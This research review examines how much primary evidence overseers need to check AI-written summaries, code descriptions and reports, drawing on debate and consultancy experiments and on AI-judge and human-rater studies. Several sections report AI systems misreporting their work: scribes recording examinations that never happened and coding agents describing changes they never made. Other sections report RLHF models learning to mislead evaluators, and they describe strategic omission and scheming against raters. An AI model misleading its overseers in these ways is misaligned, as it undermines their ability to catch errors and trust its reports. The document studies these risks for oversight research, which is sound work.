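# How much primary evidence overseers need when AI mediates information

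## What counts as direct access to primary evidence?

People who act on a document, a code change or a body of research increasingly learn about it from an AI system, and they have to decide how much of the underlying material to read themselves. For example, a manager must approve or refuse the renewal of a supplier's contract. The supplier's file contains 200 pages of delivery records, invoices, inspection reports and letters, which would take nearly seven hours to read at two minutes a page. An AI system has condensed the file to one page and recommended renewal. How much of the file must the manager still read, and which parts, to avoid approving a renewal that a careful reader of the whole file would refuse?

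The manager is the *overseer*, meaning the person, or a system acting for a person, who must decide whether to accept a report. The *assistant* is the AI system that reads the material and reports on it. The material is the *primary evidence*. For a document, this is the text; for a code change, the code and its behaviour when run; and for a research report, the cited papers or the data. A *claim* is one statement in the report that someone can check against the primary evidence, such as "the supplier delivered 96% of orders on time".

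Such a check tests the assistant's account but not whether the evidence itself is correct. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which presents a scoring scheme for AI summaries of clinical notes, makes the same distinction. If a doctor's note contains a mistake and the summary repeats it, the scheme does not count the repetition as a fabrication.

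An assistant is *misleading* when its report would lead the overseer to a false conclusion, whether or not the assistant intends this. The definition depends on the conclusion because true sentences can mislead. In *RCMN*, a study of public messages that fact-checkers had examined, Yi (2026) likewise measures misleadingness by the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports.

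Researchers study the overseer's position with two experimental methods. In *consultancy*, one AI system, or a person playing its part, argues for a single answer, and a less informed judge asks questions and decides whether to accept it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method as a baseline and had the consultant defend the false answer about half the time. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method based on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

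*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the manager's situation has the structure of consultancy, in which one model offers one answer and nobody argues the other side. In experiments, the experimenter usually assigns the model its answer, but a real assistant picks its own. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used AI judges to test the setup in which the model chooses. The judges accepted the model's chosen answer more often in consultancy than in debate, so a wrong choice was more likely to be accepted.

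### Forms of access

An overseer can see part of the primary evidence in several ways. The table lists them roughly in order of how much control the assistant has over what the overseer sees, from most to least.

| Form of access | A document | A code change | A research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The one-page summary | The assistant's description of the change | The report without its sources |
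| Excerpts the assistant selects | Passages quoted in the summary | Lines of code pasted into the description | Sentences quoted from cited papers |
| Excerpts an opponent or search tool selects | A letter found by a second AI system that argues against renewal | Lines that a rival AI reviewer flags as faulty | A contrary study that a search engine returns |
| Lookups | The page on late-delivery penalties, which the overseer chooses to open | One function, or one test run on an input the overseer picks | One cited paper, opened to check one figure |
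| Random excerpts | Ten pages drawn by lot | Five changed files drawn by lot | Eight citations drawn by lot |
| Full source, limited time | The whole file, half an hour before the meeting | Every changed line, in fifteen minutes | All the cited papers, in one afternoon |
| Full source, no time limit | The whole file, for as long as it takes | Every changed line, with freedom to run and test the program | All the cited papers and the data |

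An overseer with no access to primary evidence can rely only on general knowledge and the report's internal consistency. Argument alone helps somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about little-known technologies, with only AI-written arguments to help them. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Accuracy started low partly because the study aimed for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Even so, 57.6% accuracy on a two-way choice is a weak basis for a decision.

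An excerpt adds primary evidence only if a person or a program other than the assistant has matched it to the source. Until then it is just another claim by the assistant, which can make up a quotation as easily as any other sentence. Michael and colleagues therefore had their software highlight certified quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave AI debaters a tool that marks a quotation as verified only when it matches the text. Irving and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a coin flip, where debating heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

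A genuine quotation is still a *selected excerpt*, a passage chosen for its relevance, and it matters who or what chose it. An opponent has a reason to produce the letter that the assistant left out. A search tool has no side, but it returns only what matches the query. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the company's plain-language account of the original proposal, describes a test that changed how evidence was chosen but kept the amount fixed. The judge, an image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. Some of that gain may come from an easier question, since both debaters had to name their digit in advance. The rest suggests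 that a few details picked by opposing sides can be more informative than the same number picked at random.

*Random excerpts* allow a *spot check*, in which the overseer draws a small sample of claims and verifies each one fully. Because the assistant cannot influence which passages come up, the overseer can judge the whole report from the result. In a *lookup*, the overseer chooses what to check. This lets overseers follow their own suspicions, but people tend to look up only what the report or their experience has brought to mind.

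Having the full source can be of little use when time is short. Michael and colleagues took their questions from a reading-comprehension set in which most readers given 45 seconds with a story answered wrongly, while every reader with unlimited time answered correctly. The questions were selected for that contrast, so it does not measure how often haste leads to mistakes, but it does show that two people with the same text can have quite different access to it. Even with unlimited time, a reader may lack the expertise to understand the source. A manager who cannot read code, for example, may learn more from running a program once than from scrolling through every line.

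### Four faults in a report

*Invention* is a claim with no counterpart in the primary evidence, such as an inspection in March that nobody carried out. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, products that write up medical consultations, and found that two of them reported physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one recording, the clinician says that an examination is impossible, but the note still describes the patient's rash under an examination heading. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) classified 432 AI-written descriptions of code changes that did not fully match the code. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description of changes that the agent had never made.

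*Distortion* alters or slants something real. For example, the 82% of orders on time in the delivery records becomes "nearly all" in the summary. The clinical scoring scheme similarly separates fabrication from falsification. A distortion can also leave every figure intact. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave language models six facts relevant to a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. One version of the request was neutral, and the other was made on behalf of an institution with a goal such as increasing adoption. The goal rarely changed which facts appeared, but it moved favourable facts forward and changed the wording, as when "just $8,900" makes a maximum cost of $8,900 sound small. Because six facts fit easily into a summary, the experiment does not show how often such a goal would cause omissions from a 200-page file.

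An *omission* is something important in the primary evidence that the report leaves out. For example, page 143 of the supplier's file might contain an inspector's letter about faulty brakes that the summary never mentions. Descriptions that left out significant changes made up 22.0% of the mismatches that Gong and colleagues classified.

The remaining fault is a *bad inference from true facts*. Complaints about the supplier fell by half, and the summary concludes that service improved, although orders also fell by half. Yi's political example is a post with accurate poverty figures that invites readers to credit one US president's policies for a fall and blame another's for a rise. The post gives too little attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. Both examples suggest that a bad inference often depends on an omission.

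A bad inference is the easiest of the four to spot from the report alone. If the summary includes the reasoning, a careful manager can notice that fewer complaints prove little without the number of orders, but the manager still needs the file to find the right conclusion.

An overseer reading just the report will notice inventions and distortions only by luck, when a claim contradicts another claim or something the overseer already knows. A doctor who remembers that the consultation took place by telephone will catch the invented examination, but a colleague reading the note a year later may not. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that looks like good practice. When asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, an assistant replied that its sources did not settle the question, although one of them gave a price range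 per square foot. An AI judge that saw only the answer passed it all three times, because a checker cannot recover information that is missing from its input.

Omissions are the hardest to see. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because an omission leaves no text to point at. A manager who has handled fifty such contracts might notice that the summary doesn't mention safety, but only from knowing those other files. To someone handling their first contract, the summary would look complete.

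### Three kinds of assistant

The same missing letter could come from three quite different assistants, and the page would read the same in each case.

An assistant that makes honest mistakes leaves out the letter because it misjudged the letter's importance or lost track of it in a long file. Its mistakes occur where it is weak, whether or not the manager will check there, so a sample of its work is a fair guide to the rest.

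Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that human raters, or a model of their preferences, score highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared a model before and after such training. Human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points in one question-answering set-up and by 14.3 in programming, but correctness barely changed and the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. Khan and colleagues observed a related effect in consultancy without any retraining. The judge's accuracy fell as they selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness. Both results can occur without any intention to deceive, because selection for approval favours whatever the judge accepts, including errors the judge cannot see.

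An assistant that plans to deceive knows about the letter and deliberately leaves it out. *AVCORP* (2026), which catalogues deception strategies, describes strategic omission as a true account arranged so that the missing facts produce a false conclusion. Someone who checked every claim in such a report would find each one true. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, warned that more capable systems might "scheme" to sabotage the people or systems that rate them. Most experiments use a consultant told to defend a false answer as a substitute for this kind of assistant. The substitute is imperfect, partly because judges in those experiments expect deception, while a manager who has used the same assistant for a year without trouble is less on guard.

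### Accuracy when the assistant is right and when it is wrong

A single accuracy figure can hide the damage a misleading assistant does. Suppose an overseer makes 100 decisions, and the assistant is right about 80 of them.

| | Overseer alone | Overseer with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right (80 decisions) | 56 correct (70%) | 72 correct (90%) |
| Assistant wrong (20 decisions) | 14 correct (70%) | 4 correct (20%) |
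| All 100 decisions | 70 correct | 76 correct |

The average rises by six points, but the overseer now catches only 4 errors in 20 instead of 14, and these are the cases where oversight matters most. The average also depends on how often the assistant is right. If that share is *p*, and the overseer's accuracy stays at 90% when the assistant is right and 20% when it is wrong, overall accuracy is 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). This drops below the overseer's unaided 70% when *p* is under about 71%. If the assistant were wrong half the time, accuracy would be 55%.

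Jain and colleagues found this pattern in people. They asked paid raters to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, including 280 on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence. Showing raters the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict did not significantly change their average accuracy on those 280. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86% when the verdict was right, but fell significantly below their unaided 61.5% when it was wrong.

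That second effect is *overreliance*, which means accepting a wrong answer from the assistant when the overseer alone would have done better. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures it by recording people's answers before they see the advice, then counting how often they switch from a right answer to a wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, uses a broader definition that counts any time people accept incorrect advice, even if they would have been wrong without it. The review also describes the opposite error, under-reliance, in which people reject correct advice.

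The rate at which people follow an assistant is no substitute for the two accuracy figures. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an assistant that is right two times in three and an overseer who follows it two times in three. On three yes-or-no questions, the overseer scores three out of three by rejecting only the wrong answer, but one out of three by rejecting a right answer and following the wrong one.

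Reporting judges' accuracy separately for true and false advice also lets a reader apply a laboratory result to the workplace. Judges in the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues were right 74% of the time overall, but they were deceived in 40% of the sessions where the consultant argued for the false answer. If the sessions divided evenly, the judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth. If the same judges had an assistant that was right 95% of the time, their overall accuracy would rise to about 87%, but they would still accept 40% of its false answers.

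## How much of the source does a checker need to see?

The AI judge passed the answer about the cost of a second floor, but flagged it when Kumar and colleagues also showed it the three passages the assistant had retrieved. They made the same comparison on seven public datasets, changing only what the judge saw.

A judge's skill cannot replace access to the source passages. Suppose an assistant answers "the sources do not settle the cost." This is right if the passages say nothing about cost and wrong if they give a price range. A judge that sees only the answer has the same input in both cases, so it must flag the answer with the same probability, *q*. It catches the error with probability *q* and clears the correct answer with probability 1 − *q*. The average of the two is ½ whatever the value of *q*, so even a highly skilled judge does no better than chance.

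The general rule is the data-processing inequality from information theory. If the source *W* can affect the verdict *V* only through the judge's input *X*, then I(*W*; *V*) ≤ I(*W*; *X*), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. General knowledge helps the judge a little. A judge that knows building prices can doubt a figure of $5 per square foot, but it cannot know whether three particular passages mention a price.

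### The same judges with and without the source

In one of the datasets, people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a source document. Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 of these claims to three commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims it flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

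The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, depending on whether one compares input or output prices, but the best score without the document was about 0.19 below the worst score with it. Three judges are too few to show how well a stronger one could do from general knowledge alone.

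Checking an answer for internal contradictions did not make up for lacking the source. On a different dataset, a judge without the source found 65% of the errors that human annotators had marked. Adding a detector for self-contradiction lowered this to 30%, although the judge also made fewer false complaints. The faulty answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

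The benefit of the source varied by task. On news summaries, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and a slightly smaller share of the faulty ones, so the article helped only by reducing false alarms. On summaries of long documents, the source barely helped, raising balanced accuracy from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use a source of that length.

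### Three sentences for each claim

Kumar and colleagues tested how much of the source a judge needs, using 166 answers to questions, 133 with marked errors and 33 without. For each claim in an answer, they picked the three source sentences nearest to it. Together, the selected sentences made up 11% of the source. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest judge, either the whole source, only the selected sentences, or everything except those sentences. In a fourth version, the judge got the whole source with numbered sentences and had to cite one for each error it reported.

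| What the judge saw | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Three nearest sentences per claim (11%) | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Source without those sentences (89%) | 87.0% | Nearly triple the full-source figure |
| Full source, numbered, citation required | 92.2% | 2.88 |

With 11% of the source, the judge found 90.8% of the real errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, so it kept 98% of its recall. The researchers had also predicted that false complaints would not rise, but the complaints did rise, so the test did not meet the standard set in advance.

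The third row makes the 98% less impressive, because removing the most relevant sentences lowered recall by less than six points. A judge that finds no support for a claim tends to complain about it, and in a faulty answer some of those complaints will be about real errors. The false complaints are better evidence for the excerpts, because they stayed close to the full-source level when the judge saw the chosen 11% and nearly tripled when it saw the other 89%.

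The recall figures also depend on the scoring. A small language model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. With that method, recall on a larger sample from the same dataset was 65% without the source and 91% with it. Under a stricter rule, based on overlapping quotations, it was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the judge without the source quoted so much of each answer. No person checked the matching, and the excerpt test was a single run with one judge.

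Even with the full source, the judge made more than three false complaints about each faultless answer. Pooling the complaints from three runs accounts for some of these. An overseer who investigated every complaint would still spend much of their time checking correct claims.

All three authors work for the company Hosho. Before the relevant runs, they recorded 83 predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm the timing. They tested 81, and 49 did not meet their thresholds, including all four predictions about how to deliver the source. The broad contrasts between judges with and without the source mostly held, but most of the theory's numerical predictions failed.

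### What 11% leaves out

The 11% figure results from choosing three sentences per claim from short sources. *Fast and Faithful* (2026), which tests error detection in long documents, reports that the longest document in the dataset is 2,632 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words. If the summary of the supplier's file contains 20 claims, three sentences for each would be at most 60 sentences, or perhaps three of the file's 200 pages, while 11% of the file would be 22 pages. The experiment doesn't show which amount would be enough. Its "full source" was also a set of passages that a search tool had already selected.

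*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that a judge that checks a claim against all of a long source at once may miss a subtle contradiction, while one that checks only nearby text may miss evidence elsewhere. Its proposed method does both, checking each claim first against overlapping chunks and then against the full text. Kumar and colleagues tried two shortcuts on long-document summaries, and neither improved balanced accuracy. Selecting the passages most relevant to each claim left it almost unchanged, at 0.680 compared with 0.692. Asking the judge to restate the source before deciding lowered it from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

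Excerpts chosen by their closeness to a claim are good for catching distortions. The sentence giving 82% of orders on time is likely to be among the nearest to a claim that "nearly all" arrived on time. Inventions are harder to catch, because a March inspection missing from three excerpted sentences might still be mentioned on page 90. This may be why the judge with only excerpts made more false complaints. A checker can spot a bad inference from falling complaints only if the excerpts happen to include the number of orders.

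This method misses most omissions. If a summary never discusses safety, the inspector's letter about brakes is not near any of its claims, so nothing would lead the method to select it. The second-floor answer is an exception because it denies that the evidence exists, and the method can search the source for passages related to that denial.

The answers in the experiment contained ordinary AI assistant mistakes, not attempts to deceive the judge, and the researchers chose the excerpts. A deceptive assistant could word a claim to resemble a reassuring passage rather than the later correction. The judges were AI systems, and people may gain more or less from the same excerpts.

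Another test varied how many of the instructions a judge could see. Assistants had to follow instructions on matters such as length and format, and they revised their answers after the judge reported faults. Revision lowered the share of instructions met by 12 points when the judge saw none of them, raised it by 4.2 points when the judge saw a random 63%, and raised it by 4.8 points when the judge saw them all. However, telling the assistants to revise without any judge raised the share by 5.9 points, so partial access prevented the harm but was no better than having no judge. The result may not apply to sources such as contracts, where one unseen clause may change the meaning of the rest, because each instruction in this test could be checked by itself.

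### Wrong sources, extra documents and reference answers

Adding text does not always add evidence. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source from a different item, similar in task and length. The judge found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the correct source, it found 92% of the errors and made 7.5 false complaints per error-free answer. The judge with the wrong source seems to have found more errors mainly by complaining more.

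Irrelevant documents did less damage as long as the checker also had the true source. Adding ten of them lowered the share of errors found from 92% to 87%. They might hinder a human overseer more, who would have to read or search eleven documents.

For the news summaries, the most harmful addition was a correct, human-written reference summary of each article, even though it seemed the most helpful. With the article alone, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding the reference lowered it to 0.618 and raised false complaints from 31% of correct sentences to 70%. With the reference but not the article, balanced accuracy was 0.552, no better than the 0.565 the judge reached with neither.

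This is probably because an article can have many good summaries. One may mention a delay and another a price, and a judge comparing them can mistake a difference in selection for an error. The manager would face the same problem when using a second AI summary to check the first. On questions with only one correct answer, giving the judge the reference along with the source instead raised balanced accuracy by about 0.05.

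A wrong reference can also mislead. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool. On two of its three benchmarks, replacing the reference value with a wrong one lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often ignore a reference that conflicts with what they already believe about a factual question. Both results could be explained if judges rely on a reference most when they have no prior belief, but neither study tests this.

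### An incomplete record beside the texts

When new standards, contracts and regulations replace old ones, a list of replacements saves a checker from comparing the texts, but such lists often have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests what happens when an LLM judge has both the list and evidence that contradicts it.

They used internet standards, whose publisher keeps an exact record of replacements. Each answer cited a standard, and four judges each had to decide whether the citation was valid on a given date. The judges always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the cited standard and a related newer one. When they also saw a correct entry from the record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the replacements, so that the record listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows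 how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts alone | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge passed the answer without comment, so an overseer would have had no sign of a conflict. The judges still did worse when the record said only "no replacement recorded", which was true, and when the researchers deleted a different random half.

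When warned that the record was incomplete, three judges caught most of the cases they had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 older standards that were still valid, up from none without the warning and the same number as when it had only the texts. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing one against the other.

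In a later exploratory run, the researchers let judges report a conflict between the record and the evidence. Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, and the other judges rarely or never did. So at least one judge had often detected the conflict but had no way to report it. The two rounds of deletions covered only 36 different replacements in one field, where old and new standards often share a title. The texts alone might help less with contracts, where an amendment may look nothing like the original.

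### A plausible explanation beside the source

An assistant's report usually comes with reasons, and these can weaken a check even when the judge has the entire source. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 AI judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation for the answer. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, many about charts or medical images.

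Judges who saw no explanation rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29.7% with an ordinary justification, 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning, and 29.9% with arguments built on deliberate persuasion techniques. Generic text that only sounded like an explanation did not make the judges more accepting, so an explanation had to support the particular answer to have this effect.

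The judges also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% with an ordinary justification against 23.3% without. Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to accept. Let *R* be the rejection rate for wrong answers, *F* the rejection rate for right answers, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

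- Discrimination is *d′* = *z*(*R*) − *z*(*F*), and a higher value means the judge separates right from wrong better.
- The decision criterion is *c* = ½[*z*(*R*) + *z*(*F*)], and a lower value means the judge accepts more readily.

With the average rates in these formulas, *d′* rises only from 0.54 to 0.61, while *c* falls from −0.46 to −0.84. Cai and colleagues calculated the values for each judge and also found that explanations made judges more accepting, with no clear change in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the additional right answers judges accepted offset most of the additional wrong ones.

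Highlighting the evidence made judges less likely to reject wrong answers. In a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one. When a red box also marked the object that the answer named, they rejected 50.3%. The object was real, but it was the wrong one for the question. Similarly, a highlighted passage in the supplier's file could be genuine but fail to support the recommendation.

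Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers in the main set when explanations came with them, though Luna became more accepting on the photographs. The commercial judges ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so the figures may overstate the problem for judges that reason longer. Even on easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time by themselves, persuasive explanations lowered rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

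Telling judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to explanations alone, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it by 13%. The effect of the conservative instruction ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of one point for another, so an overseer would need to test it on the judge in use.

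## Which kinds of evidence help people when the assistant is wrong?

Explanations made most of the AI judges tested by Cai and colleagues more likely to accept wrong answers. People face the same risk, because material that helps them recognise a right answer may also make a wrong one convincing. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test this by varying what people see alongside an assistant's answer.

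In most of these experiments, the assistant made mistakes but was not built to deceive, so the results are a better guide to ordinary errors than to an assistant that picks evidence to mislead. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a comparison of tools for judging AI answers, used errors that were harder to spot. The researchers asked an AI system for plausible but incorrect answers about three articles, then edited them to match the correct answers in format and detail so that participants could not spot the errors by style alone.

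### Quotations without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed comparison. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on examples of human fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out short quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. A program checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word.

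The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, used the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it. Over the whole set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, almost 11 points below people's on the same sentences. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the assistant raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This division of work depends on the assistant's runs disagreeing when it is wrong. If it repeated the same error in every run, its measured confidence would be high and nobody would check the verdict.

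In a second wave, the researchers divided raters into ten groups. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and one saw two opposing reports. All the groups, including the one without help, could search the web for primary evidence, so the experiment measured what the assistant's material added to people's own research. The table shows the results for five of the groups on the 280 difficult sentences.

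| What the assistant showed | Accuracy on all 280 sentences | Change from no help when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | Not significant |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | Not significant |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Significantly worse |
| Two full reports with opposing verdicts | 64.9% | Not significant |

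Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised average accuracy. When the AI's verdict was right, accuracy was 79.3% with the quotations and 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with them and 61.4% without, so they did no measurable harm, but the difference is too small to count as an improvement. The quotations therefore mainly helped people judge sentences, correct or faulty, that the AI had also judged correctly.

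Raters who saw the full report, with reasoning and a verdict, showed the overreliance described earlier. They were 86% accurate when the AI was right and 69.8% accurate overall, which implies about 45% accuracy when it was wrong, worse than chance. The researchers had warned them in several places that the material could be misleading.

Which display is better on average depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right a share *p* of the time, these figures give an accuracy of about 0.79*p* + 0.64(1 − *p*) with quotations and 0.86*p* + 0.45(1 − *p*) with the full report. The full report gives higher accuracy when *p* is above roughly 74%. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would be about 82% with the full report and 78% with quotations alone. An organisation that judged the displays by average accuracy would therefore choose the full report, even though raters would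 accept more than half of the assistant's errors with it, compared with just over a third with quotations. The estimate assumes that people would respond to easier sentences as they did to these 280.

A wrong verdict did significant harm when it came with a confidence score, or with quotations and reasoning. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, led to smaller declines that could be due to chance. This suggests that supporting material can make a wrong verdict more persuasive. The assistant's reports may have been especially persuasive because the researchers chose, from runs with the same verdict, the one that a model of human preferences scored highest.

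The evidence that the full report did harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations helped. The harm had a *p*-value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand experiments. The benefit of quotations had a *p*-value of 0.023. A strict correction for the nine comparisons against the group without help would require a value below about 0.006, which the quotation result does not meet.

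In a further test, raters who saw the full report still did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had misjudged, even though raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this incentive, unaided raters' accuracy on these sentences rose from 61.4% to 67.1%.

### Practised raters

Quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly in a later wave, which Jain and colleagues opened to everyone in their pool of raters. Many raters now had experience with this or similar tasks, and unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen to 74.1%, slightly above the 73.3% that less practised raters had reached with quotations. A full report with a verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%, while the same report without the score had no significant effect.

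One explanation is that practised raters had become good at finding the evidence themselves, so the assistant's selection saved them from fewer mistakes. But the researchers did not choose who practised. Better raters may have been more likely to return, and people could take part in more than one version of the experiment.

This result suggests that experience may not protect trained overseers from a misleading verdict. A manager who has learned to find the right page in a supplier's file may gain little when an assistant quotes it, but could still accept the assistant's wrong conclusion about it. However, the raters had practised general fact-checking and were not experts in the subjects of the sentences, so an engineer reviewing familiar code might resist a wrong verdict better.

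The effect on the whole set was small because people decided only 280 of the 1,918 sentences. When several practised raters voted on each difficult sentence, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the full report and confidence score. All three figures were higher than the AI's 87.7%, so people improved on the AI even with the most harmful display, though by less than they did without help.

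Raters judged one sentence at a time, so the task mostly tested whether they could catch inventions and distortions, not whether they could notice what a longer answer had left out. An assistant could also get a false sentence past raters by choosing only the genuine quotations that supported it. Raters could look for contrary evidence in the full search results, but the assistant had also chosen the search terms.

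### Do people open the sources?

People can read quotations on the screen without extra effort, but many assistants supply only links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how links affect people answering difficult yes-or-no questions. Each person saw eight AI responses, half of them wrong. The experiment varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources.

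Links reduced overreliance, while explanations increased it. Yet people opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the benefit may therefore have come more from how credible the sources looked than from their contents. The sources were high-quality because the researchers had vetted them. A misleading assistant could attach equally respectable links to a claim they do not support, and an overseer who never opened them would not find out.

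A smaller study by Kim and colleagues suggests that reading the source helps. They watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024 to answer three questions each, first in their own way and then with suggested follow-up prompts. In 11 cases, someone gave a correct answer although ChatGPT's was wrong, and in seven of these the person had checked sources. But in four of the 30 cases in which people checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer from ChatGPT. The people who checked may also have been more careful in general.

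Further conversation with the assistant did much less. After follow-up prompts, people kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, but these changes did not correspond to changes in accuracy.

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents one click away on the same screen as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research.

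Under these conditions, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. The single click may not be the only reason the rate was so high. Participants had to assess a claim as though they were about to publish the result, which may have seemed more serious than answering a trivia question. But a serious subject does not always lead people to open sources. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with health questions, by Kim, Liao and others, in which people opened links only about 7% of the time.

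Some participants relied on explanations instead of opening every document. Among those who saw only the verdict and certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who also saw an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who also saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. But explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted specific passages from the documents, which may have made it easier to notice when the AI had misread them.

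Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. If asking for more research counts as the correct response to a wrong verdict, they made the correct choice about 69% of the time. These figures do not measure how much the documents helped, because every group could open them. That would require another group with the same claims and verdicts but no documents. Asking for more research is also easier than finding the error, and participants did it for more than a quarter of the right verdicts.

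People who trusted the AI more tended to use evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and explanations more (+0.26). Both correlations are fairly weak, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Participants rated their trust only after the task, so it is unclear whether trust reduced checking or checking reduced trust. Either way, if each overseer decides whether to open a source, the least suspicious will probably check least.

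The wording of the task may have mattered too. In early trials with three people, Warren and colleagues asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The participants often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. To make people pay more attention to the AI, the researchers then added the time limit and asked whether to use its verdict. Three people are too few to establish an effect, but staff may read less of the evidence when asked to approve an assistant's answer than when asked to answer the question themselves.

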